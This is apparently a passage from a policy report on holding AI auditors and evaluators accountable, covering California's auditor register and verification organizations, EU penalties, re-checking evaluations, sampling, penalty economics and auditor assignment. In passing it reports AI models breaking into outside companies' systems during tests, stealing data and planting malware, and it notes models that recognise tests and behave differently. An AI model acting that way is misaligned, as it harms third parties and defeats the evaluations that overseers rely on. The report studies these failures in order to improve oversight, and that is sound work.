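| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses; funding varies | Whoever the developer lets in | Access and future work |

### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), applies to anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", which is a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering these audits.

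Much of what evaluators do today may fall outside that definition. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that state law requires it to publish would probably count. A week spent trying to get a new model to write attack code might not, if the test were unrelated to any requirement of state law.

A registered auditor can't examine a company if the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. A reasonable fee isn't in itself a conflict, so a company can still choose and pay its auditor.

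The law bars people working on an audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client, but they can take one the day after they finish. The 2025 version of the bill would have banned such moves for 12 months, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That version would also have prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and limited what they could disclose about a client.

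The legislature removed all three provisions. A knowingly false report would still violate the auditor's duty to use objective and impartial judgement. Confidentiality now depends on contracts, other laws and any standards the agency adds.

Two other rules would help to expose shirking. The auditor's report has to list anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor didn't assess, along with any important gaps in its access. The auditor must also keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, so an investigator could compare the report with the work.

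But the law does not require routine inspections or repeat tests. The agency may investigate after it receives a report of a violation. The auditor gives its audit report to the client and has no duty under the law to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor's and the client's staff are therefore the people most likely to notice a false audit report, and a client that got the lenient one it wanted has no reason to complain.

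An auditor can't stop its employees from reporting violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and can't retaliate if they do. Technology industry groups opposed these provisions, arguing that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that a second set of rules would cause confusion.

If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. First it has to give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to "cure or contest" the removal. The agency will have to decide what counts as a cure, such as whether an auditor that never ran the tests described in its report can run them now.

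AB 1405 sets no fine, so the Attorney General would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud or unfair business practices. A person harmed by a false report would likewise have to sue under general contract, negligence or fraud law.

The new law treats accountants differently. An accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically meets the law's rules on independence and reports. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The board also controls the licence the accountant needs for all other work, so a firm that audits both AI systems and company accounts could have more to lose than an evaluator that only tests models.

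Newsom brought part of the timetable forward on September 18 with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency now has until December 1, 2027 to complete the main work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026) gives that date in one place and May 1, 2027 in another, but the May date appears to apply to the rules on independent verification organizations.

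The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, so the register may exist for about a year before registration becomes compulsory. During that year, an auditor that the agency removed from the register could presumably keep working.

### California's verification organizations

SB 813 creates an optional credential on top of registration. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge a market rate to the company it assesses but bars fees that depend on the result. An IVO may still want to please the company so that it renews the contract.

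The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow standards, and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The executive order set a deadline of May 1, 2027 for the procedures, eight months before the law's deadline.

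Each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature. The report describes the IVO's methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding, but the law does not require it to include audit results. The IVO can also redact trade secrets and security information, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. Readers might learn from these reports that an IVO had started taking most of its money from one developer, but not whether it had tested that developer's model properly.

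No developer has to hire an IVO. The main reason to hire one is that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm writing for Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An earlier version went much further. Under SB 813 in 2025, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified system was not liable for the harm unless the victim rebutted that presumption. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

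The more a clean report protects a developer in court, the more the developer would be willing to pay for a false one. The weaker protection in the final law therefore reduces the temptation to collude, though it also gives honest developers less reason to hire an IVO. A lawsuit might serve as a second check on the IVO's work, since the other side's lawyers would want to see how it reached its conclusions.

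### What California may add

Newsom's order also asked for advice on whether developers should have to host an IVO in their offices for regular audits. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order raised the possibility of having IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file.

The state published the recommendations as "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" on November 16, the day they were due, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. Newsom announced them two days later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their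 models.

IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical expertise. They would have to give state regulators their full findings, with nothing redacted by a developer's lawyers. This would make false reports easier to detect, provided the agency had staff who could understand the findings.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts who advised the state also want it to consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire their auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Assigning evaluations itself would let the state relieve that pressure, as Gujarat's reform did, but it would then need a way to keep its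 officials from favouring particular auditors.

Compulsory audits would also make a licence more valuable. An IVO can lose its licence today, but developers don't have to hire a licensed organization. If they did, losing the licence would stop an IVO from doing these audits.

The experts would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who often know what happened during an evaluation. They also suggest a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than re-checks of the auditors' work.

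None of this is law. The legislature could take up bills starting December 7, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He didn't mention penalties for auditors in that statement.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. This guarantees auditors some work, but if developers choose their own auditors, it also gives them a chance each year to replace a strict one.

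The EU's AI Act contains larger penalties, but for a different group of overseers, the notified bodies that assess products. A manufacturer normally chooses and pays the body that assesses its product. National authorities monitor these bodies and can suspend or withdraw their designation. If a national authority fails to deal with an incompetent body, the Commission can withdraw that body's designation.

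Under Article 99, a notified body that breaks its main obligations, including those on independence and competence, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized bodies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. A company that gives a notified body false or misleading information can also be fined, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

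Many AI assessments fall outside these fines. Companies that make most kinds of stand-alone high-risk software, such as programs that rank job applicants, may assess their own products. The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and notified bodies have no role. The Commission can test these models, appoint independent experts to help, and fine the developers.

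The fines for notified bodies in Article 99 of the EU AI Act don't apply when METR or Apollo Research evaluates a general-purpose model for its developer. If the evaluator writes a misleading report, the EU's main remedy is against the developer that relied on it.

### Promises without penalties

The American federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House accord of late September, President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC reported. A company can pick its own auditor under the accord, and no agency has a legal duty to check what that auditor does.

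Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this kind of gap a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair, because even a company that kept every promise in the accord could hire a careless auditor.

The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to host outside evaluators have the same weakness. They cover evaluators' access but not what evaluators do with it. An evaluator that breaks its contract could lose the work and perhaps owe damages, but only the developer could enforce the contract. A developer might well sue over a leak, but it has no reason to sue over a report that was too favorable.

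Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and that nobody has decided who should pay. Access to a developer's employees may prove as important as funding. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outside groups. If he is right, evaluators will have trouble learning what they need to know, and anyone re-checking their work will have even more trouble.

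Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that organization. Without a similar public supervisor for the AI body, the industry would be overseeing its own testers.

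The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). OpenAI supports the bill. Freedman and Hadfield expect it to create a market in which insurers, auditors and cybersecurity firms build expertise outside the AI companies.

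Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield both have a stake in the IVO model. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill. Hadfield developed an earlier version of the idea with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and was one of the four experts who advised California on its November recommendations.

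The policy researcher Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks that licensing alone would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, which the government had also certified. Any penalty for a faulty rating would come years later and probably be small, whereas losing a client hurt an agency immediately. He also cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of only $745,000.

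Hadfield and Clark wanted the private overseer to be able to impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Scholl also points out that Fathom's version lacks this power, so the most an IVO can do is refuse or withdraw certification. Doing so cuts off its own income, so an honest IVO would lose income each time it found something serious.

His comparison would be much weaker if the state assigned IVOs to developers. Slow penalties needn't make the idea unworkable either, because a regulator could re-check reports within weeks instead of waiting for a disaster.

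### When the test itself causes harm

The best-documented failures in AI evaluation this year came from how people ran the tests, not from their reports. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies' systems months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another.

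Meta reported a similar incident soon afterwards, in which a model got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a security company evaluating its models. A developer has an interest in blaming its contractor, so Meta's explanation does not settle which of them was responsible.

Neither Anthropic nor its contractor noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic found them by reviewing its records after OpenAI revealed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield point out that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or confirmed what happened.

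A wrongly connected test environment looks more like carelessness than misconduct, and nobody has suggested that a developer bribed an evaluator to leave one open. But the failure harmed outside companies that had no contract with the evaluator and no say in the test. A penalty that applies only to false reports would not cover this kind of failure.

The response has included California's lawsuit against OpenAI and an order in which Newsom asked whether developers should have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. Both concern developers, not evaluators. If a similar accident happened to an IVO after California's new procedures take effect, the agency could treat it as a lapse in cybersecurity and suspend the IVO. An ordinary registered auditor might avoid even suspension if the test was not a covered audit.

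### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could hold AI auditors accountable by revoking their accreditation "or other means". Fines and inspections are the obvious candidates for those other means, since the PCAOB uses both. Brundage and colleagues want a private body because they think a government agency would struggle to keep up with changes in AI.

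They also want an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties. An organization might qualify to test for cyberattacks but not to judge biological risks. This would let the body withdraw one endorsement from a weak auditor without shutting the auditor down.

Another proposal from Brundage and colleagues is for policymakers and developers to protect auditors from legal trouble for good-faith safety work, but only if the auditors follow established practice. An auditor that cut corners would lose that protection and could be sued. Brundage and colleagues would also impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

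One objection is that a regulator of AI auditors would have little to enforce. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told California's legislature in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources. A regulator can't fairly punish an auditor for failing to follow a method that experts haven't agreed on. Even without an agreed method, though, it could punish an auditor for claiming to have run a test that it never ran.

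Funding is another difficulty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for published assessments of audit quality. If most of that money came from AI companies, the people assessing the auditors would depend on the same firms as the auditors do. A compulsory levy would reduce that dependence, because no company could stop paying after a result it disliked.

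The new body would also have to recruit from the small pool of evaluators it was meant to inspect, which would increase the risk of another leak like the one involving KPMG.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Its premise that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they choose is overstated, because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models. The clearinghouse would have strong power over evaluators, since it could cut off their income as well as their credentials. Someone would need to oversee how it used that power.

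### Penalties for public regulators

Public regulators can fail too, usually by doing too little. The best example in AI is the enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The 2021 law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit of them each year and publish a summary. Employers choose and pay their auditors.

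In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one that appeared to be breaking the law. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations.

The department relied largely on complaints, but had received only two about hiring tools in the period the audit covered. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, to see what happened to complaints. Three-quarters of their test calls did not reach the department properly.

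This was a re-check of a regulator, much like Gujarat's re-checks of auditors. Some of the 17 companies might have had a defence, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision. But the department was unlikely to find the 17 by waiting for complaints, since job applicants often don't know that software has ranked them.

The Comptroller could publish the findings and recommend better procedures, but could not fine the department or dismiss anyone. The findings are relevant to AB 1405, which also relies on complaints, because people outside an AI company are even less likely to know about a bad safety audit than a job applicant is to know about a bad hiring tool.

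American courts are better at stopping a regulator from acting than at making it act. A company can sue over an unlawful order, but someone who thinks an agency should have inspected a company usually can't sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. A legislature can change this by writing a specific duty into law, such as a requirement to inspect every developer once a year.

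The shutdown power that California's experts recommend has the same imbalance. According to UA.News, an order to halt a dangerous model would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The state's emergency agency would investigate afterwards and update its guidance. These safeguards apply when the state issues an order, and would do little about an official who saw the danger but didn't issue one.

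Federal inspectors general can examine an agency's records, interview staff and publish what they find. They can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors but, like New York's Comptroller, can only recommend changes. An official who takes a bribe for a favourable decision commits a federal crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, but neglecting to check is rarely a crime.

Legislatures can hold hearings, rewrite a regulator's duties, cut its budget or abolish it. The threat is real, as the PCAOB's experience in 2025 showed, but a regulator can face it for annoying powerful companies as well as for neglecting its work.

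Staff discipline has the same problem. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staff member, describes how senior officials this year fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the federal government. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and was fired within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the time that powerful new models were causing alarm, and could not even communicate with other agencies. Nothing in the account suggests that the centre had tested a model badly.

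According to the same commentary, the administration was blocking wide releases of new models without having decided what a developer must do to win approval. If so, officials had no standard to apply consistently, and a court, an inspector general or Congress would find it hard to show that any official had failed to meet one.

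## Which results carry over to AI oversight, and what design follows?

A legislature could subject AI auditors to re-checks and penalties like those in Gujarat and in American accounting. These measures would work only if someone can repeat an evaluation, there are enough audits to sample from, auditors lose more by lying than they gain, and an honest report of a danger has some adverse consequence for the developer.

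### Can anyone repeat an AI evaluation?

An engineer in Gujarat could return to a plant within days and repeat a reading. An AI evaluation is harder to repeat because the result depends on the wording of the task, the software around the model, the scoring method and the company hosting the model.

This affects even simple tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. Popular programs for running such tests differ, for instance, in how much randomness they allow in the model's answers.

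Still, some re-checks work. The research organization Epoch AI ran the GPQA benchmark itself and found no statistically significant differences from the scores developers had reported for their top models. GPQA has fixed answers and many people can run it, so a developer that inflated its score would clearly risk being caught.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are much harder to repeat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission, part of which used AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely. The AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Each result came from a single run.

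The other part tested two models on hacking tasks. A search of the records found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An honest evaluator who trusted these results could have made a model look safer than it was.

A second team might not notice such mistakes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an AI judge scored the same responses twice with almost perfect agreement (0.96, where 1 is perfect), while different AI judges agreed less. A second team that used the first team's judge would therefore repeat most of the judge's errors. If it used a different judge, it would find disagreements, but these would not show whether the first team had been honest.

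Audit results also depend on the tools. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested Petri, a program in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour. When the probing model was given a codebase to work with, it sometimes drew out less bad behaviour, so two honest teams could get different results because one had supplied more material.

The model may change between the first test and the second. A company can update a model and keep the same name, so *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) records the time of each run as well as the model's name. Even an unchanged model may perform differently when its servers are busy. Anthropic has noticed scores varying with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. A developer can avoid this problem by reserving computers for its tests, but outside evaluators can't easily do the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate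 audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

These problems are less serious if the evaluator keeps good records. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* distinguishes between rescoring saved answers, which gives the same result if the scoring rules stay the same, and generating new answers, which may give a different one. A regulator could use both, after checking that the tests took place.

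| Re-check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records | Time-stamped logs, ideally from the developer's servers as well as the evaluator's | Tests that nobody ran or that stopped early |
| Score the saved answers again | The answers and the scoring rules | Results that the evaluator misreported |
| Run the tests again | A frozen copy of the model and the original set-up | Invented answers, or tests too weak to find the danger |

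Little of this happens now. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) rates the reproducibility of developers' safety conclusions as "near zero", because outsiders can't trace the methods behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication. OpenAI had said it would work with outside testers when it thought a release needed deeper testing, but had not explicitly committed to having its evaluations repeated.

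A law could require developers to keep frozen copies of their models and evaluators to keep their records. This would be less effective against models that recognise a test and behave differently during it, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes as a growing problem. Two teams running the same test could then both be falsely reassured. A re-check that agrees with the original report is therefore good evidence that the evaluator did the work, but weaker evidence that the model is safe.

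### Seven developers are very few

Suppose a law covers seven developers, each audited once a year, and a regulator re-checks 20% of the audits, the rate at which Gujarat re-checked readings. The regulator would re-check an average of 1.4 audits a year. If each audit independently had a 20% chance of being selected, the regulator would re-check none in about one year in five.

The regulator would do better to re-test a random fifth of the findings in every audit. If each audit contains 50 findings, that means ten re-tests per audit and 70 in total. An auditor that falsified one finding would still have a 20% chance of having it re-tested. An auditor that falsified five would have a 69% chance of having at least one re-tested. If re-tests detect only half of the false findings they cover, its chance of exposure would be about 42%.

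Sampling works less well if the client needs only one false finding. A developer might accept 49 honest findings in a report if the auditor hid the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator should therefore re-test the most dangerous items every time and sample the rest, much as American inspectors choose audits partly by risk and partly at random.

A regulator could learn what makes reports more accurate, for example by choosing some findings at random, telling evaluators that it will definitely re-test them, and comparing their accuracy with that of the other findings. Re-testing individual findings doesn't help it learn whether developers have become safer, because there are only seven developers, and even Gujarat's 960 plants were too few for a precise comparison.

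The small number of developers also makes each client more valuable to an auditor. If there are only seven possible clients, losing one means losing a seventh of the market. Stein and colleagues think public bodies may need to do more of the auditing when there are few developers and the risks are high and uncertain. They estimate that this could take hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction.

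### What an auditor can lose and a developer can gain

In this example with invented figures, an auditor will lose a $3 million contract if it writes an honest report. If it writes a lenient report and the regulator catches it, it will lose $20 million in penalties and future business. Leniency stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 15%, because 15% of $20 million is $3 million. Re-testing a fifth of the findings would be enough if re-tests catch at least three-quarters of the false ones.

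Now suppose a false report is worth $500 million to the developer, perhaps because it can release a model months earlier. With a 20% chance of detection, the auditor expects to lose $4 million by lying, but it also keeps the $3 million contract. A bribe of slightly more than $1 million, about 0.2% of the developer's gain, would therefore make lying worthwhile.

To deter the developer through the auditor alone, the auditor would need about $2.5 billion at stake, which no evaluator has. The regulator can also punish the developer. Under the earlier rule, the two penalties together, multiplied by the chance of detection, must at least equal the gain. The developer's penalty would still have to be about $2.5 billion, because the auditor's $20 million stake reduces it by less than 1%.

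Penalties can curb auditors' leniency toward developers whose repeat business they want. They can also curb shirking, because an auditor who skips a test saves only what the test would have cost. But they can't stop a developer much richer than the auditor from buying a favorable report.

The example may make bribing an evaluator look too easy. Evaluators who take bribes can lose their careers and their freedom as well as money, and many would refuse $1 million, or even $10 million, on principle. But a developer can keep raising its offer, or offer something harder to recognise as a bribe, such as a job.

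Some proposed schemes assume away the corruption they are meant to prevent. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a system in which several auditors vote on each add-on to an AI model, and those on the losing side forfeit money. It finds that honest voting is the only stable strategy for an auditor, but the calculation assumes that most other auditors are honest and that any bribe is smaller than the reward for an honest vote. These assumptions may be reasonable for a small add-on, but not for a report worth $500 million.

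### What an honest bad report costs the developer

Gujarat's reform mainly reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had reason to think the regulator would close them or cut off their power. An AI developer likewise needs reason to expect a severe penalty if an honest report finds misconduct.

In the $500 million example, a report that the model is dangerous would have to cost the developer at least $500 million. If it cost only $50 million, the developer could release the model, accept the bad report and keep $450 million of its gain.

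A regulator could also penalize a developer by delaying its model's release instead of fining it. If each month of early release were worth $100 million (another invented figure), a five-month delay would cancel a gain of $500 million. The regulator would need the legal power to order the delay, and developers would have to believe it would use that power.

Stein and colleagues recommend that developers decide before an audit how they'll respond to each possible result, and that governments connect audit results to enforcement. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but without enforcement a developer could still change its mind when it saw what a delay would cost.

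Much of the evidence that auditors improve when someone checks them should carry over to AI once evaluators keep usable records. The evidence also suggests that the companies they audit then improve, but that improvement depends on penalties that governments have mostly not created for AI companies.

### Models built for AI oversight

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, similar to compulsory audits by California's verification organizations. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, good tests cost the regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor tests cost nothing and catch no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

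Paying private regulators a government bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch would not keep companies safe. A company with a good regulator behaves safely, so the regulator spends 1 unit and earns no bounty. Regulators then switch to cheap tests, and companies become unsafe again. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's model, too, paying inspectors by the number of violators they caught failed to make them work hard enough.

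Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2 and taking it back from any that missed an unsafe company. A regulator with good tests then earns 0.2, while one with cheap tests earns nothing. In their simulations, many but not all regulators invest in good tests under this rule.

The rule assumes that the government finds out about missed violations. If the government found only one in five, a regulator with cheap tests would keep its payment four times out of five. The payment would then have to exceed 5 units instead of 1 to make good tests worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme only works if the government can monitor AI companies independently. They don't model collusion, and they warn that rewards from developers "may overpower any incentives the government might offer". Some private regulators might also stay out of a market in which one missed danger could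 ruin them.

Their comparison with direct government regulation is relevant to the choice between checking overseers and checking developers. If the government's own inspectors detect unsafe behaviour as well as the best private regulators do, direct regulation deters all the unsafe behaviour that society wants to prevent. The private market leaves some of it undeterred, because some regulators still use cheap tests.

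Bova and colleagues still prefer the private market, because the government's inspectors also slow companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. They add that this delay matters less when an accident would harm many people outside the company. Their model therefore gives some support to direct audits of the most dangerous systems, if the government can hire good enough inspectors.

In another model, inspectors decide how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation is worth 10 to him. He'll inspect only if at least one company in ten is breaking the rules. If the fine goes up, companies are more careful at first. The inspector then has less to find and inspects less often, until violations return to one in ten. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to AI. It cites laboratory experiments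 in which heavier punishment did reduce inspections but deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

One way out of the paradox is to fix the inspection rate in law, so that inspectors can't inspect less often when violations become rare. They would still need a reason to do each inspection properly.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask how a regulator can keep out companies that break the rules without driving away those that follow them, when any test can be wrong by chance. In their scheme, companies pay a fee to enter the market, and their test results determine how much they can earn there. A company that knows its system is bad expects to lose money and stays out, while one with a good system expects a profit despite the risk of an unlucky test result.

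Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if every mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a rule limits an AI system's error rate to 15% for men and 15% for women. One model has an error rate of 20% for men and zero for women, and another has the reverse. Both fail, but a company that randomly sent half its users to each would have an error rate of 10% for both groups and pass without improving either model. A regulator that sets several requirements at once is especially likely to leave this kind of loophole.

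A simulation from October is less relevant to auditors' conduct. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six developers, an evaluator, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. Keeping tests private narrowed the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction for most tests but widened it for a few, which suggests that secrecy doesn't always make a test more informative. Dave and colleagues did not test penalties for evaluators, and describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses.

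### Who selects and pays the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick one that understands its technology and can protect its secrets, but it can also pick a lenient one. Gujarat's reform stopped audited firms from choosing their auditors by assigning them at random, and it paid the auditors from a central pool.

For AI, the state could choose each auditor by lot from those qualified for a particular kind of test, and pay the auditor from a compulsory levy on developers. Stein and colleagues likewise suggest a pool of auditors with different expertise, and a mix of public money and industry fees. Developers could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one that also works for a competitor.

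The lottery may have few auditors to choose from. If only two groups can test for biological risks, the developer will keep meeting the same people, though it can't reward them with the next contract. Publishing the qualifying criteria and the results of each draw would make it easier to spot officials who favoured certain auditors.

An assigned auditor still needs access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator must be able to run tests and repeat them. In the twelve AI evaluation projects they studied in Africa, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, money and model access needed to run them were at most partly independent.

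The law should give every assigned auditor, and whoever re-checks its work, a right to the same access. If the developer could decide how much each auditor saw, it could still reward friendly auditors with more access.

### How much to re-check

In the $3 million example, re-testing 20% of findings is enough if the re-tests detect at least three-quarters of the false ones. If they detect only half, the regulator has to re-test 30%. The regulator should estimate that share before choosing a sample size, for instance by trying its re-tests on reports with deliberate errors.

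The regulator could use a high re-check rate with moderate penalties or a low rate with severe ones. Laboratory evidence is mixed on which works better, but many AI evaluators are too small to pay a severe penalty.

The cheapest checks can cover everything, so software can score all of the saved answers again while the regulator repeats only a fifth of the tests. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit, repeating that fifth might cost $60,000 to $120,000, plus the cost of setting up the tests again.

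A regulator also needs to know whether the model has changed since the audit. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of general tests that costs less than $50 to run and repeats the same questions every day. It can't show whether a model has become dangerous, but an unexpected change in the answers would be a reason to examine the model again.

Evaluators shouldn't know which findings the regulator will re-test until they've submitted their final report and records. Otherwise they could repair those findings, as KPMG did with the audits it knew inspectors would examine.

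A regulator could also test evaluators with planted cases, following Rahman's proposal for testing a monitor. For example, the regulator's staff could train a model to misbehave in one particular way and give it to evaluators without telling them. Evaluators might recognise an artificial case, though, and making convincing ones would take skilled staff. A single missed case shouldn't lead to a penalty, because even a careful evaluator could miss one.

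### Separating error from misconduct

Honest teams will sometimes get different results by chance. Suppose two teams each ask the same model 100 different questions of the same kind, and it gets about half of them right. Their scores will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. A regulator that re-tested ten such findings per audit and treated every gap of that size as an offence would accuse 40% of honest auditors.

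An honest auditor would have three or more such gaps among ten findings only about 1% of the time. That many gaps would justify an investigation, but any penalty should depend on what investigators find in the records.

The clearest offence is describing the work falsely, such as by reporting a test that wasn't run, leaving out a result or secretly changing the set-up. An evaluator who followed the stated method and disclosed its limits shouldn't face a penalty just because the conclusion was wrong.

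A lenient evaluator could comply with this rule by choosing a test that was unlikely to find anything and describing it accurately. The regulator can reduce that risk by setting minimum methods and requiring evaluators to file their test plan before they see any results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that confirming a safety comparison would require a common protocol and fixed versions of the source data. However, minimum methods go out of date quickly in AI, and evaluators might keep using them because they are easy to defend.

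Carelessness needs its own standard. Seah and colleagues recommend checking the tasks and records to confirm that a model could have succeeded. An evaluator who read the records of the failed hacking attempts would have had a good chance of finding the misnamed file. Once that check is standard practice, a regulator could reasonably treat skipping it as careless.

### Sanctions that a regulator can use

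If revoking an auditor's licence is the only penalty, a regulator may never impose it. The United States has the same difficulty with its largest accounting firms. If only two testers were qualified to assess biological risks, losing one could leave several AI developers without an audit. The regulator therefore needs milder penalties and a substitute who can take over the work, which could be a government testing institute.

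The regulator could make a careless evaluator repeat the work at its own expense and publish a correction. If the carelessness is serious or repeated, the regulator could suspend the evaluator from one type of test. An evaluator that lies deliberately could lose its fee and licence, and the people responsible could lose their right to work on audits. The regulator would refer bribery to prosecutors.

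Penalties should depend mainly on how serious the conduct was, and less on how many times the regulator has caught the evaluator. If the first detected lie led only to a warning, an evaluator with a 20% yearly chance of exposure could expect to lie for about five years before being warned. At $3 million a year in contracts, it would have taken in about $15 million by then.

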